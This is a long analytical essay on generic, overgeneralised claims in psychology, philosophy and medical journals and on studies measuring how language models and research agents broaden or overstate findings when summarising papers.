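Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, read 533 articles published from January 2022 to May 2023 in four leading medical journals. All reported prospective studies, which follow participants forward in time. They coded whole articles, not just titles, highlights and abstracts, and found generics about the results in 246 of them (46%). That is about half the psychology rate, even though a whole article has far more places for a generic to appear. Those 246 articles contained about two such generics each on average.

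Experimental philosophers survey people's intuitions about matters such as free will and knowledge. In *Hasty Generalizations Are Pervasive in Experimental Philosophy*, Peters and Lemeire (2023) coded 171 articles from eight philosophy journals. Of these, 119 (70%) contained at least one "unrestricted" claim, meaning a broad conclusion without a hedge, a past-tense verb or a narrow quantifier. Of the 646 unrestricted claims, 612 were generics. The rest were claims such as "most people think", and some articles may have had only those, so at most 70% contained generics. Peters and Lemeire also left out sentences with "may", which DeJesus's team had included, so different rules could explain part of the gap between 70% and 89%.

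DeJesus's team later looked at developmental psychology journals and found generics in the titles, highlights or abstracts of 73% of articles.

| Articles | Parts coded | With at least one generic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (1,149) | Title, highlights, abstract | 89% |
| Developmental psychology | Title, highlights, abstract | 73% |
| Experimental philosophy (171) | Abstract, results, discussion, conclusion | At most 70% |
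| *The Lancet* (141) | Whole article | 77% |
| *BMJ* (54) | Whole article | 69% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (228) | Whole article | 39% |
| *JAMA* (110) | Whole article | 12% |

As in psychology, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found no evidence that medical articles with generics had larger samples, or samples from more countries. They also coded a wider group of "generalized" claims, which included treatment recommendations and statements about most patients as well as generics. Of the 285 articles with such claims, only five mentioned the participants' country or region in those claims. Another 29 gave a reason to think the result would hold across nationalities.

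An author can have a good reason without writing it down. For many treatments nationality may not matter, but sometimes it does. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee cite evidence that clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, was less effective in Pacific Islanders.

### How much does house style explain?

The four medical journals offer the best comparison for detecting an effect of house style, because the same coders applied the same rules to all of them. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid "speculation and overgeneralization" and to draw only conclusions that the results directly support. In its guidelines for trials, *The Lancet* asks for a "general interpretation" of the results and, according to Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, doesn't specifically warn against overgeneralizing. This difference is consistent with the gap between 12% and 77%, but the journals may also differ in many other ways,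 such as their editors, authors and article length. "General interpretation" may also just mean an overall interpretation. Comparing the same journal before and after a change in its instructions would be a better test.

Titles account for some of the difference between psychology and medicine. *Content and form of original research articles in general major medical journals* examined 100 randomly chosen articles from each of these four journals, published from 2011 to 2020. At most two titles per journal mentioned a result. Medical authors therefore have almost no chance to put a generic finding in the title, where psychologists probably use generics most. Titles can't explain why *The Lancet* and *JAMA* differ, since they rarely mention results in either journal.

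Highlights also seem to matter in developmental journals. *Developmental Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Child Psychology*, which require them, tended to have higher rates of generics than *Child Development* and *Developmental Psychology*, which do not. Some of that difference may arise because highlights give coders more sentences to check. Articles that fully reported participants' race and ethnicity had fewer generics. Describing the sample may remind authors of its limits, or careful authors may both report these details and avoid generics.

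### From a few models to "AI"

AI research has a similar problem, except that its samples consist of models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a class instead of the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Such claims are also becoming more common. Before statistical correction, the odds that an abstract contained one rose by 23% per year, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 55% in a year.

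To show the harm this could do, Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, without web search or other tools. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it gives up on AI altogether. Researchers do often test weak models. On an index of model capability, the median paper's model trailed the best one available at the time of testing by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

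Claims about AI as a class also go out of date faster than most, because next year's models may behave differently from this year's in a way that next year's five-year-olds probably won't. Gringras and Salahshoor don't say the conclusions are false, since the best model might have failed the same test. Their 52.5% may include claims that aren't strictly generics, because a past-tense sentence can also be about AI as a class. Studies of how "language models" summarise research also test particular models, so the same caution applies to them.

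### Habit, space and ambition

Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that scientists generalize automatically and often fail to notice. To state exactly whom a finding covers, a scientist would have to consider every way of dividing a population into people it applies to and people it doesn't. For 100 people there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than 10³⁰ and too many for anyone to consider. Even with only a few traits, the number grows quickly. Three yes-or-no traits produce eight subgroups and 256 ways of including or excluding them, and five traits produce 32 subgroups and over four billion ways. Some overgeneralization is therefore unavoidable, and Peters, Krauss and Braganza use "bias" only for the kind that people could avoid if they paid attention.

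This explains why nobody can state the exact scope of a finding. It doesn't explain why people make their claims too broad rather than too narrow, since "the participants improved" takes no calculation either. Peters, Krauss and Braganza use psychology to explain that. In the memory experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, participants misremembered about 64% of certain statements with "many" as generics, and a distracting second task made no significant difference. In other experiments, people who had to explain why objects belonged to a category were worse at handling exceptions. Explaining things is part of scientists' work, so they may be especially prone to this.

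But those participants were not scientists. The best-known evidence about scientists is a 1971 survey by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which psychologists at professional meetings placed about as much confidence in an average from a small sample as in one from a large sample. This statistical mistake doesn't show how the psychologists would have worded a conclusion. The evidence about wording is more anecdotal. DeJesus and colleagues reported "unintended generics in our own published writing".

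Journal conventions and career incentives may also explain the use of generics. Generics are short and, according to TheScienceBreaker, fit the usual advice to write actively and concisely. Researchers also want to reach a wide audience and appeal to funders. Callanan told UC Santa Cruz that the challenge is to report findings in a way that is "honest and also gets the work noticed".

Lack of space could explain why authors leave out participants' ages and nationalities, but not why they use the present tense, since "improved" is the same length as "improves". The high rate of generics in highlights may be due to their short length, or to authors using them to state conclusions, whereas abstracts also have to cover methods and results.

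If ambition leads authors to use generics, they should have something to gain from them. In experimental philosophy, articles with more generics had somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.23), and a later analysis of the 1,149 psychology articles found a similar link. In medicine, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found no link between generics and citations. None of these comparisons shows that generics increase citations, since authors may state important, well-supported findings more confidently, and such findings may also be cited more. Authors might also use generics because they mistakenly believe that generics help.

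The title "Hasty Generalizations Are Pervasive in Experimental Philosophy" is a generic, and Peters and Lemeire explain in a footnote that they chose one because generics may be better at provoking reflection and changing behaviour.

Peters and Lemeire nevertheless think that much of the problem is unintentional, because authors often admit the limits of a study and then ignore them. In one article they quote, the authors had tested only Americans and wrote that "we can't generalize based on our findings", but then said they had provided new evidence that "people find free will and responsibility to be incompatible with determinism". Of the 335 medical articles that mentioned limits on who the results applied to, 52% still made generalized claims, compared with 56% of the 198 that didn't mention such limits.

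But an ambitious author could deliberately produce the same pattern by putting a caveat in the limitations section to satisfy reviewers and a bold conclusion in the paper for other readers. We therefore can't tell from these articles which explanation is right.

Peters, Krauss and Braganza think the two explanations are compatible. In their view, journals and funders reward broad claims, so researchers get used to making them and eventually do so automatically. This is plausible, but it means counting generics in published articles will never separate the two causes. Peters et al. call for experiments with scientists as participants.

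An experiment could test why scientists state their findings as generics. Researchers would all see the same table of results and write a one-sentence conclusion. Some would write a private note with no word limit, some would have a strict limit, and others would compete for a prize for the most widely read summary. If the private notes had as many generics as the rest, habit would be the better explanation. More generics under the strict limit would suggest that lack of space was a cause, and more in the prize group would suggest ambition. Participants could then mark anything in their own sentence that went beyond the table, to show whether they had noticed it.

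Distracting the participants would be a less useful test. Peters, Krauss and Braganza say people can correct the bias when they have enough attention available, which suggests distraction should produce more generics. But they also treat the memory experiments, where distraction made no clear difference, as evidence that the bias is automatic. They would need to say in advance which result would count against their account.

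### Which articles should a model's summaries match?

A language model that learns from journals will encounter many generics and may imitate them. The frequency of generics also varies between journals, which can distort tests of the model's summaries. In *The Lancet*, 77% of articles contain a generic, compared with 12% in *JAMA*. A model that put a generic in half of its summaries, whatever the source, would seem to overgeneralize when compared with *JAMA* articles but not when compared with *Lancet* articles. To avoid this, a test has to compare each summary with its own source.

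Even then, the result depends on which part of the source the testers compare the summary with. If a psychology paper reports percentages in its results section but uses a generic in its title, a summary that repeats the title will agree with the title but be broader than the results. If the study never supported the generic, the model will have accurately copied a mistake in the paper.

Psychologists also used generics more often in shorter summaries of their work, in 40% of the codable sentences in their highlights but only 16% of those in their abstracts. A summary of a few sentences is more like a set of highlights than a full article, so a model that writes more generics than the abstract contains may be doing what psychologists do when they shorten their own work.

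Professional summaries offer a standard for comparison in medicine. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee coded 143 short summaries of new research from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which is written for doctors. They found generics in 48% of the summaries and 46% of the research articles, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found no clear difference when they paired 100 summaries with the articles they described. The number of generics per text was similar too, but the summaries are much shorter, so generics must have made up a larger share of their sentences. A model that wrote like these professionals would therefore seem no broader than its sources if a test counted texts with at least one generic, but clearly broader if it measured the share of generic sentences.

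## What happened when ten language models summarised research papers?

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a whole summary as generalized if it contained even one generalized conclusion, and they compared each summary with its source text. By that measure, most of the models wrote more broadly than their sources, and some did so far more often than others. The published tables support this result for medical abstracts, but they also suggest that the score largely measures verb tense.

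### How the test worked

The researchers collected 200 abstracts, half from the four medical journals discussed above and half from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The paper describes them as the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, counting back from December 2023. That can't be the full procedure, because two of the paper's examples, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, date from March 2023 and June 2022. By December 2023, each journal had published far more than 25 newer research articles.

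In January 2024 the researchers chose four models that were then widely used: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Anthropic's Claude 2. In March 2025 they tested six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They accessed some models through an API, which lets a program send text to a model and set its temperature, and others through the ordinary chat website, where the temperature is hidden. They used both methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

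The study used three main prompts. The simple prompt just asked for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Four of the ten models (LLaMA 2, Claude 2, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) received only the simple prompt. Most of the API summaries were generated at a temperature of 0.7, and 400 summaries were generated at 0.

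Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles. These articles all reported prospective clinical studies, and experts had also summarised them in NEJM Journal Watch.

Two specialists in corpus analysis and science communication coded every text as generalized or restricted, using criteria the team had registered in advance. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But those 100 texts are only about 2% of the total, and the paper mentions blinding only for the third coder. High agreement also shows only that people can apply the criteria consistently, which isn't hard when they are judging whether a verb is in the present tense.

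### Coffee and weight-loss surgery

*Acute Effects of Coffee Consumption on Health among Ambulatory Adults* (2023) reports a trial with 100 adults. For 14 days, they received text messages randomly instructing them to drink caffeinated coffee or avoid caffeine. The researchers were mainly interested in premature atrial contractions, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's upper chambers. Participants had 58 a day with coffee and 53 without.

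- The abstract: coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" than avoiding caffeine.
- ChatGPT-3.5: coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions".

ChatGPT-3.5 changed little except the tense, but that made the result of one statistical test sound like a fact about coffee, especially to a reader who takes "significantly" to mean "by much". The trial's confidence interval ran from 2% fewer contractions to 20% more, so a modest increase was still possible. The abstract was also more cautious than the published pair suggests, because Peters and Chin-Yee left out its opening words, "In this randomized trial".

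ChatGPT-3.5 began its sentence with the hedge "The results suggest that", but the coders still classed the sentence as generalized.

The DeepSeek summary quoted earlier, which changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery, dates from March 2025. The paper it summarised, *Association of Bariatric Surgery With Cancer Risk and Mortality in Adults* (2022), followed 30,318 patients at one US health system, 5,053 of whom had weight-loss surgery. Within ten years, an estimated 2.9% of the surgery group and 4.9% of the others had developed a cancer linked to obesity.

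A reader of DeepSeek's version seems to lose little, if anything. It kept the comparison with nonsurgical care, mentioned that the patients were adults with obesity, and attributed the claim to the study. The bigger generalisation is in the abstract, which draws a conclusion about "adults with obesity". That usually means a body mass index of 30 or more, but everyone in the study had an index of at least 35. DeepSeek's version repeated this generalisation, but the coding ignores it because it was already in the source.

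Other examples in the paper are more worrying. One abstract reported that a procedure to restore blood flow in the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which adds a claim that the treatment works. LLaMA 3.3 summarised a comparison of two drugs that prevent blood clots after hip and knee operations. It wrote that one "is more effective" than the other, but left out the 90-day period in which the researchers had counted clots. Each of these counts the same in the scoring as DeepSeek's change from "was" to "is".

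### Broadened minus narrowed

Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts. The first is the number of specific overgeneralizations, which are summaries that contain a generalized conclusion when their source contains none. The second, the overall count, is the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the number of source texts with one.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion and 80 did not. In March 2025, ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 80 and narrowed those of 3 of the 20. The other 17 stayed generalized, so 65 summaries had a generalized conclusion, a net increase of 45 (48 − 3).

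For any model, the overall count equals the number of broadened summaries minus the number of narrowed ones, because texts that are generalized both before and after summarisation cancel out. A model that broadened 20 abstracts and narrowed another 20 would score zero, although it had changed 40 of them. The published figures fit this formula except for Claude 2, which broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13. That gives −3, but the table has 0.

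### Which models broadened most?

The table below shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one, so subtracting 20 gives the net change.

| Model and access | Batch | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (API) | 2024 | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (API) | 2024 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
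| LLaMA 2 70B (API) | 2024 | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 (API) | 2024 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o (website) | March 2025 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 (website) | March 2025 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (API) | March 2025 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (website) | March 2025 | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (website) | March 2025 | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek (website) | March 2025 | 46 | 68 | 87 |

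The study's best-known finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized "in 26–73% of cases". These are overall rates for medical abstracts, ranging from 26% for DeepSeek with the simple prompt to 73% for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the result as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The data don't show that the conclusions were inaccurate, because the coders compared the wording of each summary with its source and did not judge whether the broader claim was true.

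Across all models, all prompts and both kinds of abstract, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. For LLaMA 3.3 the odds ratio was about 39, although with the simple prompt its count of generalized conclusions was 89, about four and a half times the 20 in the abstracts.

The paper reports that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly broader than their sources: GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek. However, the result for ChatGPT-4.5 (*p* = 0.047) missed the paper's own significance threshold for this analysis, which the researchers had lowered to 0.025 because they ran several analyses.

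The Claude models did best, and the paper reports that none of them differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is convincing for Claude 2, which slightly reduced the number of generalized conclusions, but much less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number from 20 to 40. ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper reports did differ significantly from the abstracts, had 41.

A simpler calculation also counts against treating Claude 3.7 as neutral. It broadened 22 abstracts, fewer than most of the other models did, and narrowed 2. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The paper's regression, which also adjusts for temperature, prompt and repeat testing, found no significant difference for Claude 3.7. But its estimates for the models tested only through websites are imprecise, so this result is weak evidence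 that there was no difference.

### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt, which told models to avoid inaccuracies, raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of the six models that received both prompts, five produced generalized summaries of the medical abstracts more often with the accuracy prompt. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose number of generalized summaries fell from 31 to 24.

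Individual models differed widely around the average. LLaMA 3.3, which had little room to get worse, rose from 89% to 93%, while DeepSeek rose from 46% to 87%. The paper's discussion says the accuracy prompt raised the overall count "by up to 15%" in some models, with ChatGPT-4o as the example, but the same table shows a rise of 41 percentage points for DeepSeek.

The systematic prompt had no significant effect on average, but the models again differed. It raised DeepSeek's count by 22 and lowered LLaMA 3.3's by 13.

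These results are a good reason not to assume that asking for accuracy will keep a finding within its original limits, but they don't show that such requests backfire in general. The study used one wording of the request, and the published counts for each newer model come from one run per prompt. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the length of the summaries. If the accuracy prompt led some models to write more, there would have been more sentences in which a generalized conclusion could appear, and one such conclusion was enough for a summary to count as generalized.

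Lowering the temperature to 0 seemed to help, but the 76% fall in odds is a rough estimate, and the published standard error implies a range of about 50% to 88%. The estimate also depends on 400 summaries that the paper's table of counts leaves out, so we can't see how much each model improved. The researchers couldn't set the temperature of the models they tested only through websites, so those models can't have contributed to the estimate, and we don't know whether a lower temperature would have helped with ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek.

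### Against the experts

For the 100 full-length articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with summaries written by experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.35 times as high in the expert summaries as in the articles, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the models' summaries, the odds were 6.72 times those of the articles and 4.85 times those of the expert summaries.

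The result for full articles is more striking than the one for abstracts. Because the articles were longer, they had more chances to be classed as generalized, yet the models' summaries were still classed that way more often.

The figure of 4.85 is an average over six sets of 100 summaries, and the sets differ widely. The odds ratios below come from the coefficients in the paper.

| Summaries | Compared with the articles | Compared with the expert summaries |
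|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (API) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4 (website), first test | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 (website), second test | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 (website), third test | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o (website), March 2025 | 24 | 17 |
| DeepSeek (website), March 2025 | 41 | 29 |

Four of the six sets come from GPT-4 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT-4 when the researchers began collecting summaries. More summaries from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek would have raised the average. Some from Claude would probably have lowered it, but no Claude or LLaMA model summarised the full articles. The smallest difference from the experts, for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, has a *p*-value of 0.017, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers set for this comparison.

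If half of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the model summaries had one. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the "nearly five times as likely" in many reports.

The experts also set a demanding standard. The second sentence of the NEJM Journal Watch summary of the coffee trial describes the 100 participants as healthy, with a mean age of 39 and no atrial fibrillation or heart failure. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, so the models might compare better with a typical press release. The researchers also didn't ask the models to write as medical experts.

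### Abstracts with no room to broaden

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 must have come from the 100 abstracts in the multidisciplinary journals. A model could therefore broaden at most 12 of the multidisciplinary abstracts, compared with 80 of the medical ones.

Subject matter is probably part of the reason. As Lemeire's example of sound waves shows, a physicist may well mean a claim to cover every case, and would normally state it in the present tense. A clinical trial is about particular patients, and medical journals tend to report its results in the past tense.

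The difference has a large effect on the results for the older models, the only ones with published counts for both kinds of abstract. Their eight sets of summaries come from three prompts each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the simple prompt for LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. Summed across these sets, there are 179 more generalized summaries than generalized source abstracts. The medical abstracts account for +183 and the multidisciplinary ones for −4.

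This doesn't mean that the models respected the limits of findings in *Nature* and *Science*, because the coding could not detect a summary that made an already general claim more general, for example by changing "mice" to "mammals". Narrowing was also easier to find in these abstracts, since 88 could be narrowed and only 12 could be broadened. The multidisciplinary abstracts therefore provide very little evidence either way, and the main finding is best read as one about summaries of medical research.

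The medical set has the opposite imbalance. Peters and Chin-Yee justify their focus on broadening by pointing out that narrowing was much rarer. But only 20 of the medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion that a model could have narrowed, which explains some of the difference between 48 broadened summaries and 3 narrowed ones.

### Was the score mostly about tense?

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also published the number of summaries that contained each type of change. These figures cover all 200 abstracts, and a summary could contain more than one type.

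| Model and prompt | Specific overgeneralizations | Past to present tense | Non-generic to generic | Recommendation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, systematic | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 33 | 33 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple | 41 | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, systematic | 39 | 39 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 47 | 47 | 47 | 10 |
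| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 43 | 43 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude 2, simple | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The first two columns of numbers are identical. The number of summaries that changed from present to past tense also equals the number of narrowed summaries in all eight sets.

The same summaries are very likely counted in both columns, given the definitions, though equal totals alone don't prove it. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are too, as in "should be considered". A text with either will therefore almost always have a present-tense conclusion, so the label "generalized" depends on whether the text states any result in the present tense. It would apply to a summary that kept every number but said that "60% of patients improve", and not to one that dropped every number but said that "patients improved".

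The paper also reports that the most frequent change across models and prompts was from quantified claims to generics. The generics column has the largest figure in six of the eight rows, but with the accuracy prompt it ties with the tense column for GPT-4 Turbo and falls below it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The generics figure can exceed the number of overgeneralizations because a summary may add a generic when the original text already had some other present-tense conclusion, which leaves the label unchanged.

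More importantly, the "non-generic to generic" category includes changes of tense as well as lost quantifiers. The paper puts the pair about weight-loss surgery in this category, though the original sentence had no quantifier such as "most" or "62% of". It became a generic when "was" became "is". The study therefore doesn't show how often models replaced a statement about some or most patients with one about patients in general.

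Recommendations contributed little. Across the eight sets, the models added a recommendation in 40 summaries and removed a recommendation in 58. They added slightly more than they removed with the accuracy prompt (17 and 13), but removed about twice as many as they added with the other two prompts.

A score that follows tense can still be useful, because a change of tense may come with more serious changes, as in ChatGPT-4o's summary about gestational diabetes. But tense made little or no difference to laypeople in the surveys described earlier, so much of what the study counts as broadening may have little effect on what the public believes. The paper doesn't break down the six newer models' scores in this way, so we can't check whether they follow tense as closely, but the coders used the same definitions.

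Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to expecting a summary to be as cautious as the abstract, because abstracts are among the most restrained parts of a paper.

### Were the newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* broadened this into a claim that language models are becoming less "intelligent" in "each new version". It also listed LLaMA among the models that were five times as likely as experts to oversimplify, although that comparison did not include LLaMA.

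The paper's percentages for specific overgeneralizations exaggerate the gap between the older and newer models. The older models' percentages are shares of all 200 abstracts, including the 88 multidisciplinary ones that no summary could broaden, while the newer models' percentages are shares of the 100 medical abstracts alone. GPT-4 Turbo's 20.5% and ChatGPT-4o's 48% are therefore not comparable.

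On the medical abstracts alone, with the simple prompt, only two of the six newer models produced a larger number of generalized summaries than GPT-4 Turbo (50) and LLaMA 2 (51). These were ChatGPT-4o (65) and LLaMA 3.3 (89). DeepSeek produced 46, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the two newer Claude models produced 40 and 31. With the other two prompts, DeepSeek produced far more than GPT-4 Turbo, so its ranking depends on how the user phrases the request.

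Comparing each model with its predecessors supports the paper's conclusion more strongly. Claude went from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions, and LLaMA went from 51 to 89. OpenAI's models went from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, an exception that Peters and Chin-Yee mention. DeepSeek had no earlier version in the study.

But for two of these three families, the interface also changed between versions. The researchers used the API for Claude 2 and the website for both of its successors. The counts above for OpenAI's older models also come from the API, and those for its newer ones from the ChatGPT website. A chat website can add hidden instructions and use its own settings, so a difference between versions may be partly due to the interface.

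The tests on full articles suggest that the choice between API and website could matter. GPT-4 Turbo's odds ratio relative to the articles was 2.8 through the API, and 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 in three tests through the website. The third website test therefore had about three times the odds of the API test, with the same model. However, the estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap, and for abstracts the researchers found no significant difference between the websites' unknown temperature and a temperature of 0.7. ChatGPT-4o's odds ratio of 24 is higher than any of GPT-4 Turbo's, so the interface alone probably doesn't explain it.

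LLaMA is the only family in which the researchers used the API and a temperature of 0.7 for both the old and the new version. It also had the largest increase, so the newer LLaMA model does seem to have broadened claims more than the older one. But one pair of models from one company can't establish a trend across the industry.

Repeating the test on the same systems is now difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI also scheduled API versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026 (*Deprecation notice*). The LLaMA models are easier to test again because Meta released them for download.

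Grawitch tried the three prompts on two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text. The kinds of generalization the study had flagged did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that a test on one article is only anecdotal.

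## Does the broadening appear in newer models and other tasks?

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study on later models, apart from Grawitch's informal check of two. We therefore don't know how often current models broaden the conclusions of papers they summarise.

Several studies from 2026 come close to answering this question. They cover newer models or related tasks, but they measure different things. Some test whether models drop the limits on a claim's scope, and some test whether they drop hedges. Others count all unsupported claims together, so an invented side effect counts the same as a missing age limit.

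### Reports that draw on many sources

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which tested systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents partly support it but don't justify a claim that strong or that broad. This measures lost scope and lost certainty on a single scale.

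To score a report, a model picks out the main conclusions, along with their hedges and conditions. It searches every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion, and again for anything that limits or contradicts it. GPT-5 then weighs the evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand as written, 2 means it only needs a caveat, and 3 means something important, such as the scope or the level of confidence, has to change. A score of 4 means the conclusion needs to be much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means it needs replacing.

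The table shows the results for 65 questions about AI research. DR Tulu and QUEST are open systems built for this kind of work.

| System | Conclusions scored | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 430 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 443 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 445 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 404 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 435 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
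| DR Tulu | 408 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

At least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more on three other sets of questions, so newer models still overstate what their sources support. But these percentages aren't comparable with the 26–73% from the 2025 test, which counted whole summaries rather than individual conclusions. Luna's reports had about seven conclusions each, so if each conclusion had an independent 29% chance of scoring 3 or more, about nine in ten reports would contain at least one that did.

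The scores are also rough. Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, and one of them gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that GPT-5 had given 3 or more. GPT-5 was also more lenient than that researcher towards Luna and stricter towards Gemini Deep Research, so the gap between the two systems was 1.33 points by GPT-5's scores but 0.75 by the researcher's. Luna and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, but bias towards OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because judge models from Google and Anthropic put it at about 1.5 points.

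Singha Roy and colleagues describe lost scope as one of three recurring patterns in the smoothing, but they don't report how much of the smoothing it accounts for. In one example, a report claimed that models using self-attention (a common neural network design) are "much more computationally efficient", but the cited evidence showed lower training costs only for some of these models, in particular comparisons. In the other two patterns, reports combined separate findings into an untested conclusion or used phrases such as "definitively proves".

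Unread sources may explain some of the overstatement. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results (for Luna, extracts with a median length of 585 characters), so they couldn't report limits that those results left out. Unread sources can't explain the 2025 results, because Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models the text to summarise.

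Singha Roy and colleagues therefore reran Luna and Sonnet 5 on 61 of the questions, with web search off and the full text of the cited documents in the prompt. Most of the overstatement remained. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5.

Adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence lowered the shares to 12% and 25%. In the 2025 test, by contrast, asking for accuracy made most models' claims broader. This may be because a general request for accuracy doesn't specify how strongly to state a conclusion.

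### Papers that AI wrote from raw results

A model that writes a paper has to work out the limits of its claims from the data, whereas one that summarises a paper can copy the limits already stated there. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 specialised AI agents that turns a folder of code and results into a finished conference paper. Software recalculates every number from the raw results, and one agent compares each claim with a ledger of what the data support.

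Two people then audited five finished papers by hand, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent.

| What they checked | Number checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences citing other work | 82 | 1 |
| References | 78 | 0 |
| Sentences making claims | 178 | 5 |

The wrong number was a p-value that the auditors couldn't reproduce. All five errors in the claims were overreach. One paper by ScientistCrew opened its abstract with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", where label noise means wrong labels in the training data. The single agent's paper on the same study had "Label noise hurts simple classifiers". But the study tested only one linear model, logistic regression. Another paper claimed that F1, a performance measure, "does not improve". That was true on average, but F1 improved in one setting in the paper's table.

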